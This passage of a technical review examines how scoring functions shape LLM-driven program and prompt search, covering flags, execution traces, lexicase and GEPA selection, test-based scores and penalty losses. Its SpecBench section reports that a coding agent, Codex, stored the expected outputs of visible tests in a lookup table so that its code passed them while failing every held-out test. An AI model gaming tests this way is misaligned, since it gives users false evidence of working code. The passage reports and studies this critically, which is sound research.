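before it finds an improvement, where *m* is the number of settings of the coupled fields that raise the score. The argument is short. Any candidate that leaves even one coupled field at its baseline value gets the baseline score, so trying it reveals nothing. That leaves the candidates that change every coupled field. Each of the κ fields has *d* − 1 other values, which makes (*d* − 1)<sup>κ</sup> combinations. Now imagine an opponent who knows the order in which a search will try these combinations and puts the *m* good ones at the end. The search has to try (*d* − 1)<sup>κ</sup> − *m* + 1 of them to be sure of an improvement. A search that chooses at random gives the opponent no fixed order to exploit, but it still needs a number of the order of (*d*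 − 1)<sup>κ</sup>/*m* on average.

In Silva's programs, a register field has eight possible values, so it can change to seven others. Changing three coupled register fields together gives 7<sup>3</sup> = 343 combinations, only one of which is right, and changing five gives 16,807. An operation field has 54 possible values, so changing three together gives 53<sup>3</sup> = 148,877 combinations and changing five gives about 418 million.

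The formula doesn't help with two-valued fields, because (2 − 1)<sup>κ</sup> is 1 however large κ is. If the coupled fields are known, the search only has to flip them all. Silva therefore works out a separate example in which the correct value of each two-valued field is random. The *k* fields are divided into blocks of κ, and the score rises by one step each time another whole block is correct. Blocks count in order, so a block adds nothing until all the earlier ones are correct. With blocks of three, a string in which only the first seven bits are correct gets credit for two blocks and nothing for the seventh bit. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield had studied the same landscape in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* under the name Royal Staircase.

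The best possible search needs, on average,

1 + (*k*/κ) × (2<sup>κ</sup> − 1)/2

candidates. A block of κ two-way fields has 2<sup>κ</sup> settings, and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order in which the search tries them. On average, (2<sup>κ</sup> − 1)/2 wrong settings come first. There are *k*/κ blocks. The candidate that gets one block right also tests a setting of the next block, so success in a block costs no extra attempt until the very last one, which adds the 1. With 12 fields, the numbers are:

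| Fields that must be right together (κ) | Number of steps | Average candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,048.5 |

The top row is a counting score and the bottom row is a needle. Most of the benefit of partial credit comes from the first few steps. A single intermediate step, after six fields, cuts the average search from 2,048.5 candidates to 64, while going from four steps to twelve saves only eight more. The size of the steps matters much more than the size of the problem. With 24 fields in blocks of three, the search needs 29 candidates on average, but with all 24 fields coupled it needs more than eight million. It may be enough for a score designer to find one or two accurate milestones and leave the rest of the landscape flat.

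Finding those milestones takes knowledge of the problem. Silva also proves that when only an exact match earns credit and there is a single solution, each bit of information a user builds into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. Cutting a search from a million candidates to a thousand therefore takes at least ten bits.

Users can rarely work out coupling width in advance, because Silva shows that even deciding whether it is above zero can be computationally intractable. A low value also doesn't guarantee an easy search. The trap is the hardest landscape in the table above, but the coupling width at its false peak is zero, because changing only some of the bits lowers the score and so no set of bits meets the strict definition. Silva also gives a looser definition, which only requires that partial changes not raise the score, and under it the trap has the maximum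 width.

Claude helped Silva develop and check the proofs, and Silva reports having reviewed them. Readers don't need to rely much on trust for the central bound, though, because they can follow the whole argument, and when there is one right answer the bound reduces to one that Droste, Jansen and Wegener had already published for needle-in-a-haystack functions.

The experimental support is weaker. Silva's search system had up to ten minutes for each of 3,914 sequences and found a program for 2,383. Almost every failure ran to the time limit, and only six sequences ended between the slowest success and the limit. This gap is consistent with exponential growth in search time, but it is weak evidence for it because the system runs a series of different methods, each with its own deadline, and the time taken to find a program depended mostly on which method found it.

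### The flag problem in software testing

Software testers met plateaus in practice long ago. In search-based software testing, the candidates are inputs to a program, and the search looks for one that makes the program run a particular piece of code. Suppose that code runs only if *x* equals 42:

```
is_match = (x == 42)
if is_match:
    run_target_code()
```

The variable `is_match` is a flag, which can only be true or false. The flag gives a search the same information for *x* = 43 as for *x* = 1,000,000. If *x* is a 32-bit integer, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a search without repeats would try about 2.1 billion of them on average. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) calls this the flag problem.

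The usual remedy is a branch distance, which measures how close a condition came to being true. For an equality test, *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) uses a formula that goes back to work by Korel in 1990. Here the distance is |*x* − 42|, which is zero when the condition holds. An input of 1,000 has a distance of 958 and 999 has a distance of 957, so the search can move toward 42 by following the smaller distance. Starting from 1,000, it reaches 42 after 958 improvements in steps of one, and larger steps take far fewer. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) uses the same condition as an example of a landscape with neither plateaus nor local optima.

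A flag hinders search because the program has already reduced the comparison to true or false by the time it reaches the `if`. Testers can rewrite the program to keep the comparison visible, which they call a testability transformation. For example, if a program checks whether a word equals "Hello", the rewritten version can count the letters that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced. "Jello" is then one change away and "Help" two, although both fail the original check. Programs in Scratch, a programming language for children, often check whether two figures on the screen are touching. The testing tool for Scratch replaces that yes-or-no answer with the distance between the figures.

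Code is often nested inside several conditions. Testers then add an approach level to the branch distance. *SHIFT* (2026) defines this level from the position of the first condition that failed. An input that gets past two of three conditions has a better approach level than one that fails at the first, and the branch distance ranks inputs that fail at the same condition. The combined score therefore improves in a step when an input passes a condition, and gradually as it gets closer to passing the next.

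These remedies do not remove plateaus from real software. The 2025 replication study found that the landscapes of 23 web services were mostly flat and that flags were a main cause. Earlier work on testing small units of code had found the same.

### Language models are not blind searchers

An LLM that could read the three lines above would propose 42 without needing the distance or the flag. The theory of needles and coupled fields covers searches that learn about a candidate only through its score, but an LLM also reads the task, earlier programs and often their output. Georgiev and colleagues make this point about AlphaEvolve, whose LLM bases its edits on the parent program's logic and the user's advice instead of changing characters at random.

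Silva gives an example of a problem that has the flattest possible score landscape but is easy to solve by reading the data. A class of small programs hides a binary number in *k* fields, and every wrong setting scores zero. A search by score needs at least (2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1)/2 attempts on average, but anyone who looks at the first term of the target sequence can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per field.

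Reading the code does not always help in this way. If the condition compared a cryptographic hash of *x* with a stored value, an LLM could understand every line and still have to guess *x*. Silva proves a more general result, on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, that every reasonably fast method will miss some short programs that exist, whatever information it uses.

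An LLM's knowledge raises its chance of guessing coupled parts correctly. Suppose a solution has κ coupled parts and the LLM gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then gets them all right with probability *q*<sup>κ</sup>. A generator that picks one of 54 operations at random has no realistic chance with 12 coupled fields. One that gets each field right 90% of the time succeeds in 28% of its attempts, so it needs three or four on average. But the success rate still falls exponentially as κ grows, and with 100 coupled parts the same generator succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Better models can cross wider plateaus, but they can still fail on a problem with enough coupled parts.

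### What error messages and execution traces add

Text from the evaluator can also make up for a flat score. Silva's 12 two-way fields take 2,048.5 attempts on average under a strict pass-fail check. If the check still returned only pass or fail, but each failure came with a message naming one wrong field, the search could correct one field per attempt. A first guess has six wrong fields on average, so the search would need seven attempts on average, the same number as with a score that moves one field at a time.

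*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning from language feedback is never harder than learning from scores, and that in certain environments it can be exponentially more efficient. The result depends on feedback that carries information about the answer, so a message that only repeats that the candidate failed would not help the search.

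Experiments on harnesses show how large the effect can be. A harness is the code around a language model that controls what goes into its prompt, which tools it can use and how its answers are read. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searched for better harnesses, using the coding agent Claude Code to generate candidates. The agent could open the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. A trace is a record of a run, including the prompts, the model's answers and the tool calls, so it can show which step went wrong.

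On a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues compared this full access with two restricted versions. With scores but no traces, the best harness reached 41.3% accuracy and the median 34.6%. When the agent also received summaries written by an LLM, the best fell to 38.7% and the median was 34.9%. With full traces, the best reached 56.7% and the median 50.0%, so even the median harness was more accurate than the best from either restricted version.

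In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) report a similar comparison for a system that searches for harnesses that are accurate, safe and cheap to run. On one synthetic text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. They suggest that adding summaries lowered accuracy because the summaries left out which of several model calls had failed.

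The two comparisons should not count as independent confirmation, because MoMHa extends Lee and colleagues' system and its three figures are nearly identical to figures in the earlier paper. One of those earlier figures, 34.9%, was a median, not a best result. Mukherjee and Tanjim's broader test also found a much weaker effect. Replacing the traces with a single score left average accuracy unchanged at 53.9% across seven kinds of task and lowered it from 78.1% to 75.4% on three safety tasks. Traces therefore helped a great deal on one task but made little difference on average.

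In Lee and colleagues' "scores only" version, the agent could still read the code of earlier candidates, and it had a modern LLM's knowledge of programming. The experiment therefore measures what traces add for a generator that is already well informed. It does not test how an LLM would do with only a score, or with a strict pass-fail check in place of the graded accuracy that all three versions used.

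Traces can also be very long. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding setting, one evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic material, while earlier methods of this kind used 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. No current prompt can usefully hold that much, so the agent had to search the files for what it needed, opening a median of 82 per round.

### What a flat score still costs an informed generator

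Even with such text to guide the next edit, most systems still use scores to choose which candidates to build on. According to *AGAR* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the LLM that edits programs uses intermediate information, such as feedback from a run, but a score applies to the finished program and doesn't show which part produced it. On a plateau, the LLM may therefore make a sensible edit that leaves the score unchanged, which gives the search no reason to keep it. If a solution needs three such edits, the search may drop the first two before the LLM can make the third. Meta-Harness avoids this by letting the agent decide which earlier candidates to read and build on, with no rule for choosing parents.

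AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled without a smooth score, which suggests that the lack of one can hinder search even when a strong model reads the programs' output. Georgiev and colleagues observed this while working on 67 mathematical problems but did not test it by deliberately flattening a score, so some of the problems without smooth scores may have been harder for other reasons.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe two ways to change the landscape without changing what counts as a good result. The first is to search over programs that build an object instead of over the object itself. Suppose the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or four-link loops. A direct search adds and removes links, and it can get stuck at any of countless irregular networks that no single change improves. Short programs can build few of those networks, so a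 search over short programs may never encounter them. The best network is highly regular, and a short program can build it.

The second is to have the LLM write search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for constructions, and its score is that of the best one it finds. One LLM call can thus start a fast search through millions of constructions. If a plateau or dip is narrow enough, the program can cross it in the time allowed without further LLM calls. The drawback is that the winning program is often hard to interpret, although people can still study the construction it found.

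A user watching a run usually sees only that the best score has stopped rising, not why. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives some clues from visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. An LLM wrote the starting programs, and a genetic search then edited them without the LLM's help. The genetic search found four more correct programs, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. Scores on some tasks rose in small steps, while others stayed flat for several generations before a sudden jump.

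In some failed runs the score stayed flat and low, probably because the available operations could not express the rule at all, in which case a longer run would not help. In others it stayed flat but high, which suggested a local optimum that larger edits or a fresh start might escape. Some scores were still rising when the budget ran out. These interpretations of score curves from a small experiment are uncertain because some scores jumped suddenly, and before the jump, a run that is about to succeed looks the same as one that is stuck.

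## Share of tests passed

The simplest partial-credit score for a program that comes with tests is the fraction of tests it passes, *k*/*n* if it passes *k* of *n*. An evaluator must run every test to compute this score, so it cannot save time by stopping at the first failure.

Some systems also give partial credit within a test. SEIDR, in which LLMs write programs and then repair the ones that fail, compares a program's printed output with the expected output line by line. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) defines a test's score as the number of matching lines divided by the number of lines in the longer output. A program that gets three of four lines right scores 0.75 on that test, and one that produces an error message scores 0. SEIDR can then average these scores over all the tests.

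### What the count assumes

Counting passes makes sense if each pass is worth about the same. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the answer is "no" in seven of ten tests. A program that always prints "no" scores 0.7 without using the number. A program that uses a correct method but prints "Yes" and "No" instead of "yes" and "no" scores 0 if the evaluator compares the text exactly. A search guided by this score would build on the first program and drop the second, which only needs its capitalization fixed.

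Averaging the pass rate on the "yes" tests with the pass rate on the "no" tests would lower the constant program's score to 0.5, but it would not help the program with the capital letter. Grishina and colleagues saw a similar mistake in some of SEIDR's programs. These had the right algorithm but used one input written into the code instead of reading their input, so they gave the same answer on every test.

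The count also treats each test as separate evidence, although one bug can make many tests fail. In the median task from the first section, one program sorted the list correctly and lacked only the rule for lists of even length. That program scores about 0.8 if eight of ten tests use lists of odd length, but about 0.2 if eight use lists of even length. If 100 tests always pass or fail together, they give the search no more information than one test, so the count becomes a strict check.

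Building on the top scorers also assumes that a program that passes more tests is easier to repair. Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models‑Generated Code*, where they used random edits to evolve programs written by LLMs. On a task called Indices of Substring, CodeLlama's programs typically passed 78% of the held-out tests, and evolution didn't raise that figure under any selection method they tried. On another task, Cut Vector, Llama 3's programs typically passed only 17%, and evolution corrected them completely. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a program that passes 17% of its tests can be easier to repair than one that passes 78%.

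### Lexicase selection

A total also discards the information about which tests a program passed. Suppose a search has three programs and four tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

If the search keeps the two programs with the highest totals, it keeps A and B. It loses C, the only program that can pass test 4, and keeps B, which passes nothing that A doesn't. Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, avoids this by looking at the tests one at a time:

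1. Put the tests in a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first test.
3. If more than one program is left, keep those with the best result on the next test, and continue until one remains.
4. Make that program a parent, then reshuffle the tests to choose the next parent.

With the order 2, 4, 1, 3, test 2 eliminates C. A and B both fail test 4 and both pass test 1, so they stay tied until test 3, which A wins. Test 4 comes first in a quarter of all orders, and C then becomes the parent immediately. A becomes the parent in all the other orders, so B is never chosen.

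Constant answers remain a problem. Return to the ten prime-number tests and suppose the search has a program that always prints "no", one that always prints "yes", and one with some real logic that gets four of the seven "no" tests and two of the three "yes" tests right. Their totals are 7, 3 and 6. Under lexicase selection, the program with real logic wins if it passes the first test and then beats the one constant program still in the running. The first test is a "no" test that it passes with probability 0.4, and it then beats the always-"no" program two times in five. The first test is a "yes" test that it passes with probability 0.2, and it then beats the always-"yes" program four times in five. Its overall chance is

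0.4 × 2/5 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.32

The search chooses the always-"no" program 54% of the time and the always-"yes" program 14%, so about two thirds of its choices are programs that ignore their input. It is still better than a search that builds only on the highest total, which would never choose the program with real logic.

### GEPA's selection of prompts

The same idea works for prompts, with example questions in place of tests. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, improves the prompts of a system that makes one or more LLM calls. It sets aside a group of examples for choosing parents and proceeds as follows:

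1. For each example, find the highest score that any candidate has achieved, and list every candidate that achieved it.
2. Remove each listed candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.
3. Count how many examples each remaining candidate leads or ties for the lead.
4. Pick a parent at random, with a probability proportional to that count.

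If the programs in the table were prompts, A would lead on three examples and C on one, and A would dominate B. GEPA would therefore pick A three quarters of the time and C one quarter, as lexicase does. The two methods differ on the prime-number tests, where GEPA would pick the program with real logic 6 times in 16, or 37.5% of the time, compared with 32% for lexicase.

Agrawal and colleagues chose this rule because a search that always edits the prompt with the best average can get stuck in a local optimum. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of systems that improve AI agents, notes that the rule can keep specialists that an overall score might exclude.

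GEPA still uses averages at two other points. The first comes after an LLM reads a record of the parent's run and rewrites one of the parent's prompts to produce a child. Parent and child both answer a small batch of examples, and the child joins the pool only if its average is higher. An edit that gains one example and loses another would fail this check, even if no earlier prompt had solved the gained example. The second comes at the end of the search, when, according to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the examples used for selection. An average makes sense for this final choice because the user needs one prompt that works on most questions.

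In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA beat MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, on every benchmark and with both models. Its total gain was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. GEPA also relies heavily on written feedback, which MIPROv2 does not use in the same way, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the selection rule contributed.

### SEIDR's comparison of lexicase and average scores

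Grishina and colleagues compared the selection rules directly in SEIDR. SEIDR first drafts several programs and runs them on the tests. An LLM then explains a failure in each program, and another LLM call uses the explanation to write repairs. After each round, SEIDR ranks the programs and keeps a fixed number for further repair. One version ranks them by average test score, and the other uses lexicase. Grishina and colleagues call the first version tournament selection, though a classical tournament draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best.

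The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-8B to write Python and C++ programs for two benchmarks, which makes eight combinations of model, language and benchmark. For each of the 25 tasks in PSB2, the search used 50 tests and the researchers held out another 2,000. HumanEval-X has 164 tasks with about seven tests each, and the search used all of them. The researchers ran each combination six times, with at most 100 programs per task.

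Lexicase and average scores performed about equally well in most combinations, except with GPT-3.5 writing C++, where lexicase did better on both benchmarks. On PSB2, 60 of that model's 150 C++ attempts (25 tasks, six runs each) succeeded with lexicase, compared with 24 with average scores. In Python, the same model succeeded 85 times with lexicase and 80 with average scores. Every task solved with lexicase was also solved at least once with average scores, but lexicase solved some of them more reliably.

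The settings may explain this pattern better than the languages do. For GPT-3.5 and C++, SEIDR started with two programs, wrote eight repairs per round and kept two programs each time, which allowed about 12 rounds of selection. In five of the other six combinations, it started with 10 or 16 programs and kept the same number, so the first selection discarded little or nothing. The next round required 200 or 512 repairs, so the limit of 100 programs ended the run before a second selection. The ranking could at most affect which programs SEIDR repaired first, so these five comparisons provide very little evidence about lexicase.

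The small population also hurt ranking by average score. With 16 programs instead of two, that method succeeded in 50 of the 150 C++ attempts, so lexicase's 60 is a modest improvement.

Lexicase also can't distinguish between programs that all pass the same tests. In an example run with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the scores mostly jumped from 0 to 1. A good LLM often gets a short program entirely wrong or entirely right, so for such tasks the share of tests passed is close to a pass-fail check, however the search selects parents.

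### A finer score than the count

When two programs pass the same number of tests, a search can compare how wrong their other answers are. Pinna and colleagues ranked programs by tests passed and broke ties by the total distance between their outputs and the correct ones. For numbers, the distance is the difference between them. For text and lists, it is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If the correct output is 42, an output of 41 is better than an output of 7, but a program that passes fewer tests always ranks lower, however close its outputs are.

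They tested this on the 25 PSB2 tasks with four models: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model wrote ten programs for each task. If none was correct, the researchers copied them into a population of 200 and evolved it for 100 generations without using the LLM again. Each generation used 50 tests drawn at random from 1,000, and another 1,000 served as held-out tests. They ran every search ten times.

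The researchers first compared the finer score with lexicase selection against a plain count with classical tournament selection in groups of five. Of the 43 pairs of task and model that they could compare, the new combination was better on 11 and worse on one. Nine of the 11 improvements came with the two smaller models, whose programs had more room to improve.

Pinna and colleagues also tried each change separately. These are the five pairs with the largest differences, with the median share of held-out tests passed:

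| Task and model | Count, tournament | Count, lexicase | Finer score, tournament | Finer score, lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Sums, GPT-4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Cut Vector, CodeLlama | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Leaders, CodeLlama | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Paired Digits, CodeLlama | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Solve Boolean, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The finer score produced most of the gain on Coin Sums and Cut Vector, while lexicase selection produced most of it on Leaders. On Paired Digits, either change alone made the result much worse, but the two together made it much better. This is hard to explain and may be chance, since each median comes from ten runs.

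Solve Boolean asks whether a logical expression is true or false. A program that always answers "true" would score about 0.50 if that is the right answer for half the tests. The three identical scores may therefore come from programs that give the same answer every time, though this is only a guess from the scores.

Few of these gains produced a correct program. With the finer score and lexicase selection, the median run passed every held-out test in only three of the 43 pairs. It did so in two pairs with the plain count and tournament selection, so a user who needs working code would have noticed a difference in one case.

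### Visible and held-out tests

A search can select only on the visible tests, so passing a high share of them matters only if it predicts success on other inputs. It predicts this best when the visible and held-out tests come from the same source. Grishina and colleagues chose 50 visible tests for PSB2 after checking that using 50 instead of 100 did not lower the results on the 2,000 held-out tests.

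The program a search picks tends to score higher on the tests used to pick it than on new ones. Suppose 100 programs are each right on 80% of all inputs, and the search scores them on 50 independent tests. By luck alone, the best of them will usually pass 46 or 47 tests, or about 93%. The search picks that program, but it will score around 80% on new tests.

The drop can be much larger when the held-out tests are of a different kind from the visible ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks that range from a reader for JSON files (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests mostly check features in combination. For a database, one visible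 test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in a single query.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. They ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, about 2,000 times in total. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the visible share barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests.

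The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose solution has more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap across runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in solution length, though length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation among tasks.

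#### The effect of the search strategy

Zhao and colleagues combined the agents with three ways of choosing which version of a program to work on next. AIDE explores a tree of versions and expands the one with the highest visible score. Linear search keeps revising the latest version, whatever its score. Autoresearch also makes one revision after another but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.

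None of the three search methods consistently had the smallest gap between visible and held-out scores. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its best held-out results with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Linear search did not have the smallest gap with every agent, as it should have if selection by visible score were the main cause. Even without selection between versions, an agent that sees the visible tests can write code to fit them.

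Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew as the agents took more steps.

Selecting by visible score did harm in one run on the C compiler task. Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This exploit passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it because its visible score was higher.

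#### What the gap measures

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The program may simply be unfinished, with visible tests too narrow to reveal it, so the term "reward hacking", which suggests trickery, may not fit.

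Some of the gap also comes from differences between the visible and held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different set of tests. The compiler had never been tuned to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures were on programs with errors that a compiler should reject. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check for such errors, while the visible tests check features of valid programs. A gap of this size can therefore appear without any search on the visible tests.

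Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones does not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can write the missing code but had no signal to do so. If the code is too hard for the agent, more tests only give it more targets to fit one by one.

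### Evolving tests alongside programs

Adding tests by hand takes work, and some tasks come with none. CoCoEvo has an LLM write both the programs and the tests from a description of the task, then improves them in turn. The LLM's tests are often wrong, and a correct program fails a wrong test, so a program's share of passes can be misleading in a new way.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system in *CoCoEvo*, therefore score programs by agreement. They group the programs that pass exactly the same tests and give each one the score

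√(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

Suppose nine programs pass the same four tests, and a tenth program passes eight. Each of the nine gets an agreement score of √9 × 4 = 12, and the tenth gets √1 × 8 = 8. A plain count of tests passed would rank the tenth program first. The agreement score ranks the nine higher, on the theory that independent attempts are more likely to agree when they are right. The formula comes from CodeT, an earlier method that uses it to choose among programs without evolving them.

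CoCoEvo scores each test on confidence and discrimination. A test's confidence is high if many high-scoring programs pass it. Its discrimination is the average information per check from the second section, where *p* is now the share of programs that pass the test. Discrimination is highest when half of the programs pass. CoCoEvo keeps the tests that no other test beats on both measures, then removes those with below-average confidence. In each round, it also gives the LLM the current best program and shows which of its lines the tests have run, and the LLM writes new tests for the lines they missed.

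Li and colleagues tried this on 80 problems from LeetCode programming contests, with four models and 100 LLM calls for code per problem. They then judged the final programs on the contests' own tests, which the search never saw. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Pick a sampled program at random | Pick by passes on LLM-written tests | CodeT | CoCoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
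| GPT-4o-mini | 35.25 | 37.50 | 46.25 | 49.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44.00 | 44.50 | 47.50 | 55.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.00 | 31.00 | 41.25 | 45.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.00 | 68.25 | 72.50 | 76.25 |

Choosing the program that passed the most LLM-written tests was barely better than choosing at random, and with two models it was slightly worse. The agreement score accounted for most of the improvement with three of the models, and evolution added 3.5 to 8.25 points to CodeT's results.

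In further experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder, the choice of tests strongly affected how many problems CoCoEvo solved. It solved 51.75% without evolving the tests, but only 37% when it kept the tests that the most programs failed, which was fewer than when it picked tests at random. Hard tests and wrong tests both make many programs fail, and this rule filled the test population with wrong ones.

Replacing the agreement score with the plain share of tests passed lowered the result from 55.75% to 53.5%, a difference of about two problems out of 80. Li and colleagues repeated the final choice of program five times but did not repeat the search, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

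New tests should catch a program that has stored the answers to old ones. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the task, because the same LLM writes both the programs and the tests. If it misreads the task, most of its programs may share the same mistake and its tests may expect the same wrong answers, so the wrong programs will get high agreement scores. The tests also became slightly less accurate after the second round. Li and colleagues attribute this to CoCoEvo accepting tests that separated programs well but had lower confidence. Their experiments covered single functions, where an LLM can often work out the right answer to a test by hand. Writing a correct test that combines several features of a compiler or a database is much harder.

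## Approximate error and distance from a valid solution

When a search looks for an object that obeys a set of constraints, such as spheres that never overlap, almost every candidate breaks some of them. The evaluator can give partial credit by measuring how badly a candidate breaks the constraints. Researchers call this measure a loss or a penalty. A valid object has a loss of zero, but a small loss does not always mean that a valid object is nearby.

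### Touching cylinders

Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai proved that seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can be arranged so that each touches all the others, and Georgiev and colleagues used this problem to test AlphaEvolve. Two such cylinders touch when their central axes are exactly 2 apart. They overlap if the axes are closer and have a gap between them if the axes are further apart.

Georgiev and colleagues took the distance *d* between each pair of axes, which is 2 when the cylinders touch, and added up (2 − *d*)². An evaluator that counted contacts and rejected overlaps would give a random arrangement no credit, because it has no exact contacts, and the count would stay the same while two axes moved from 5 apart to 2.001 apart. Suppose three cylinders have axis distances of 2, 2.3 and 1.9. The counting evaluator would reject this arrangement because of the overlap, while the loss is 0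 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Moving the overlapping pair to 1.95 apart lowers the loss to 0.0925, so the search can detect the improvement before the pair touches exactly.

Georgiev and colleagues report that scoring by distance made the search faster and more successful, though they give no figures for the comparison. AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10<sup>−23</sup> in two hours with seven cylinders, but never got below 0.003 with eight.

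In a drawing, the seven-cylinder and eight-cylinder arrangements would both look like valid solutions. Eight cylinders form 28 pairs, and a loss of 0.003 spread evenly over them corresponds to an error of about 0.01 per pair, or 1% of a cylinder's radius. For seven cylinders, the error per pair is about a trillionth of the radius.

Counting equations suggests why eight cylinders are harder than seven. It takes four numbers to fix the position and direction of a line in space. Moving or turning the whole arrangement changes none of the distances, which removes six numbers, so *n* cylinders have 4*n* − 6 free numbers. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs adds one equation. Seven cylinders have 22 free numbers and 21 equations, while eight have 26 free numbers and 28 equations, so a solution for eight would require a coincidence. The count doesn't rule that out, and the question is still open.

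The way a loss combines errors also affects which candidates the search builds on. Suppose one arrangement of seven cylinders has 20 exact contacts and a single gap of 0.3, and another has a gap of 0.05 between every pair:

| Score | One gap of 0.3 | 21 gaps of 0.05 | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | 20 | 0 | The first |
| Sum of the gaps | 0.3 | 1.05 | The first |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 0.09 | 0.0525 | The second |

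Squaring the errors penalizes large ones heavily and small ones hardly at all, so a search that uses squared error tends to spread the error evenly. None of the three scores shows which arrangement is easier to turn into a solution.

A loss can also fall without the search getting closer to a valid solution. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon (one with no dents) has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To look for a counterexample, Georgiev and colleagues measured how much the four most similar distances from each vertex differed. A search could shrink this error by pushing vertices together until their distances were almost the same. To prevent this, they fixed the polygon's overall width at 1 and divided the error by the square of its shortest side. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none in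 which every vertex has four.

### A penalty for an Olympiad tiling

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns a grid of 2025 × 2025 squares. The task is to place rectangular tiles on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, and to use as few tiles as possible. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that produce a tiling for any grid size, and scored each tiling by

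number of tiles + Σ |1 − *r<sub>i</sub>*| + Σ |1 − *c<sub>j</sub>*|

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the number of uncovered squares in row *i* and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the number in column *j*. Lower scores are better. If any two tiles overlapped, the penalty was infinite.

A 4 × 4 grid is small enough to work through by hand. This tiling uses five tiles, each marked with a letter, and the dots are uncovered squares:

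```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Every row and column has one dot, so the penalty is zero and the score is 5, the lowest possible for a valid tiling of this grid. Taking away tile A uncovers two more squares. The first two rows then have two uncovered squares each and the first column has three, which gives a penalty of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Other arrangements score as follows:

| Arrangement | Tiles | Penalty | Score |
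|---|---|---|---|
| The tiling above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the diagonal uncovered | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The tiling above without A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One tile over the whole grid | 1 | 8 | 9 |
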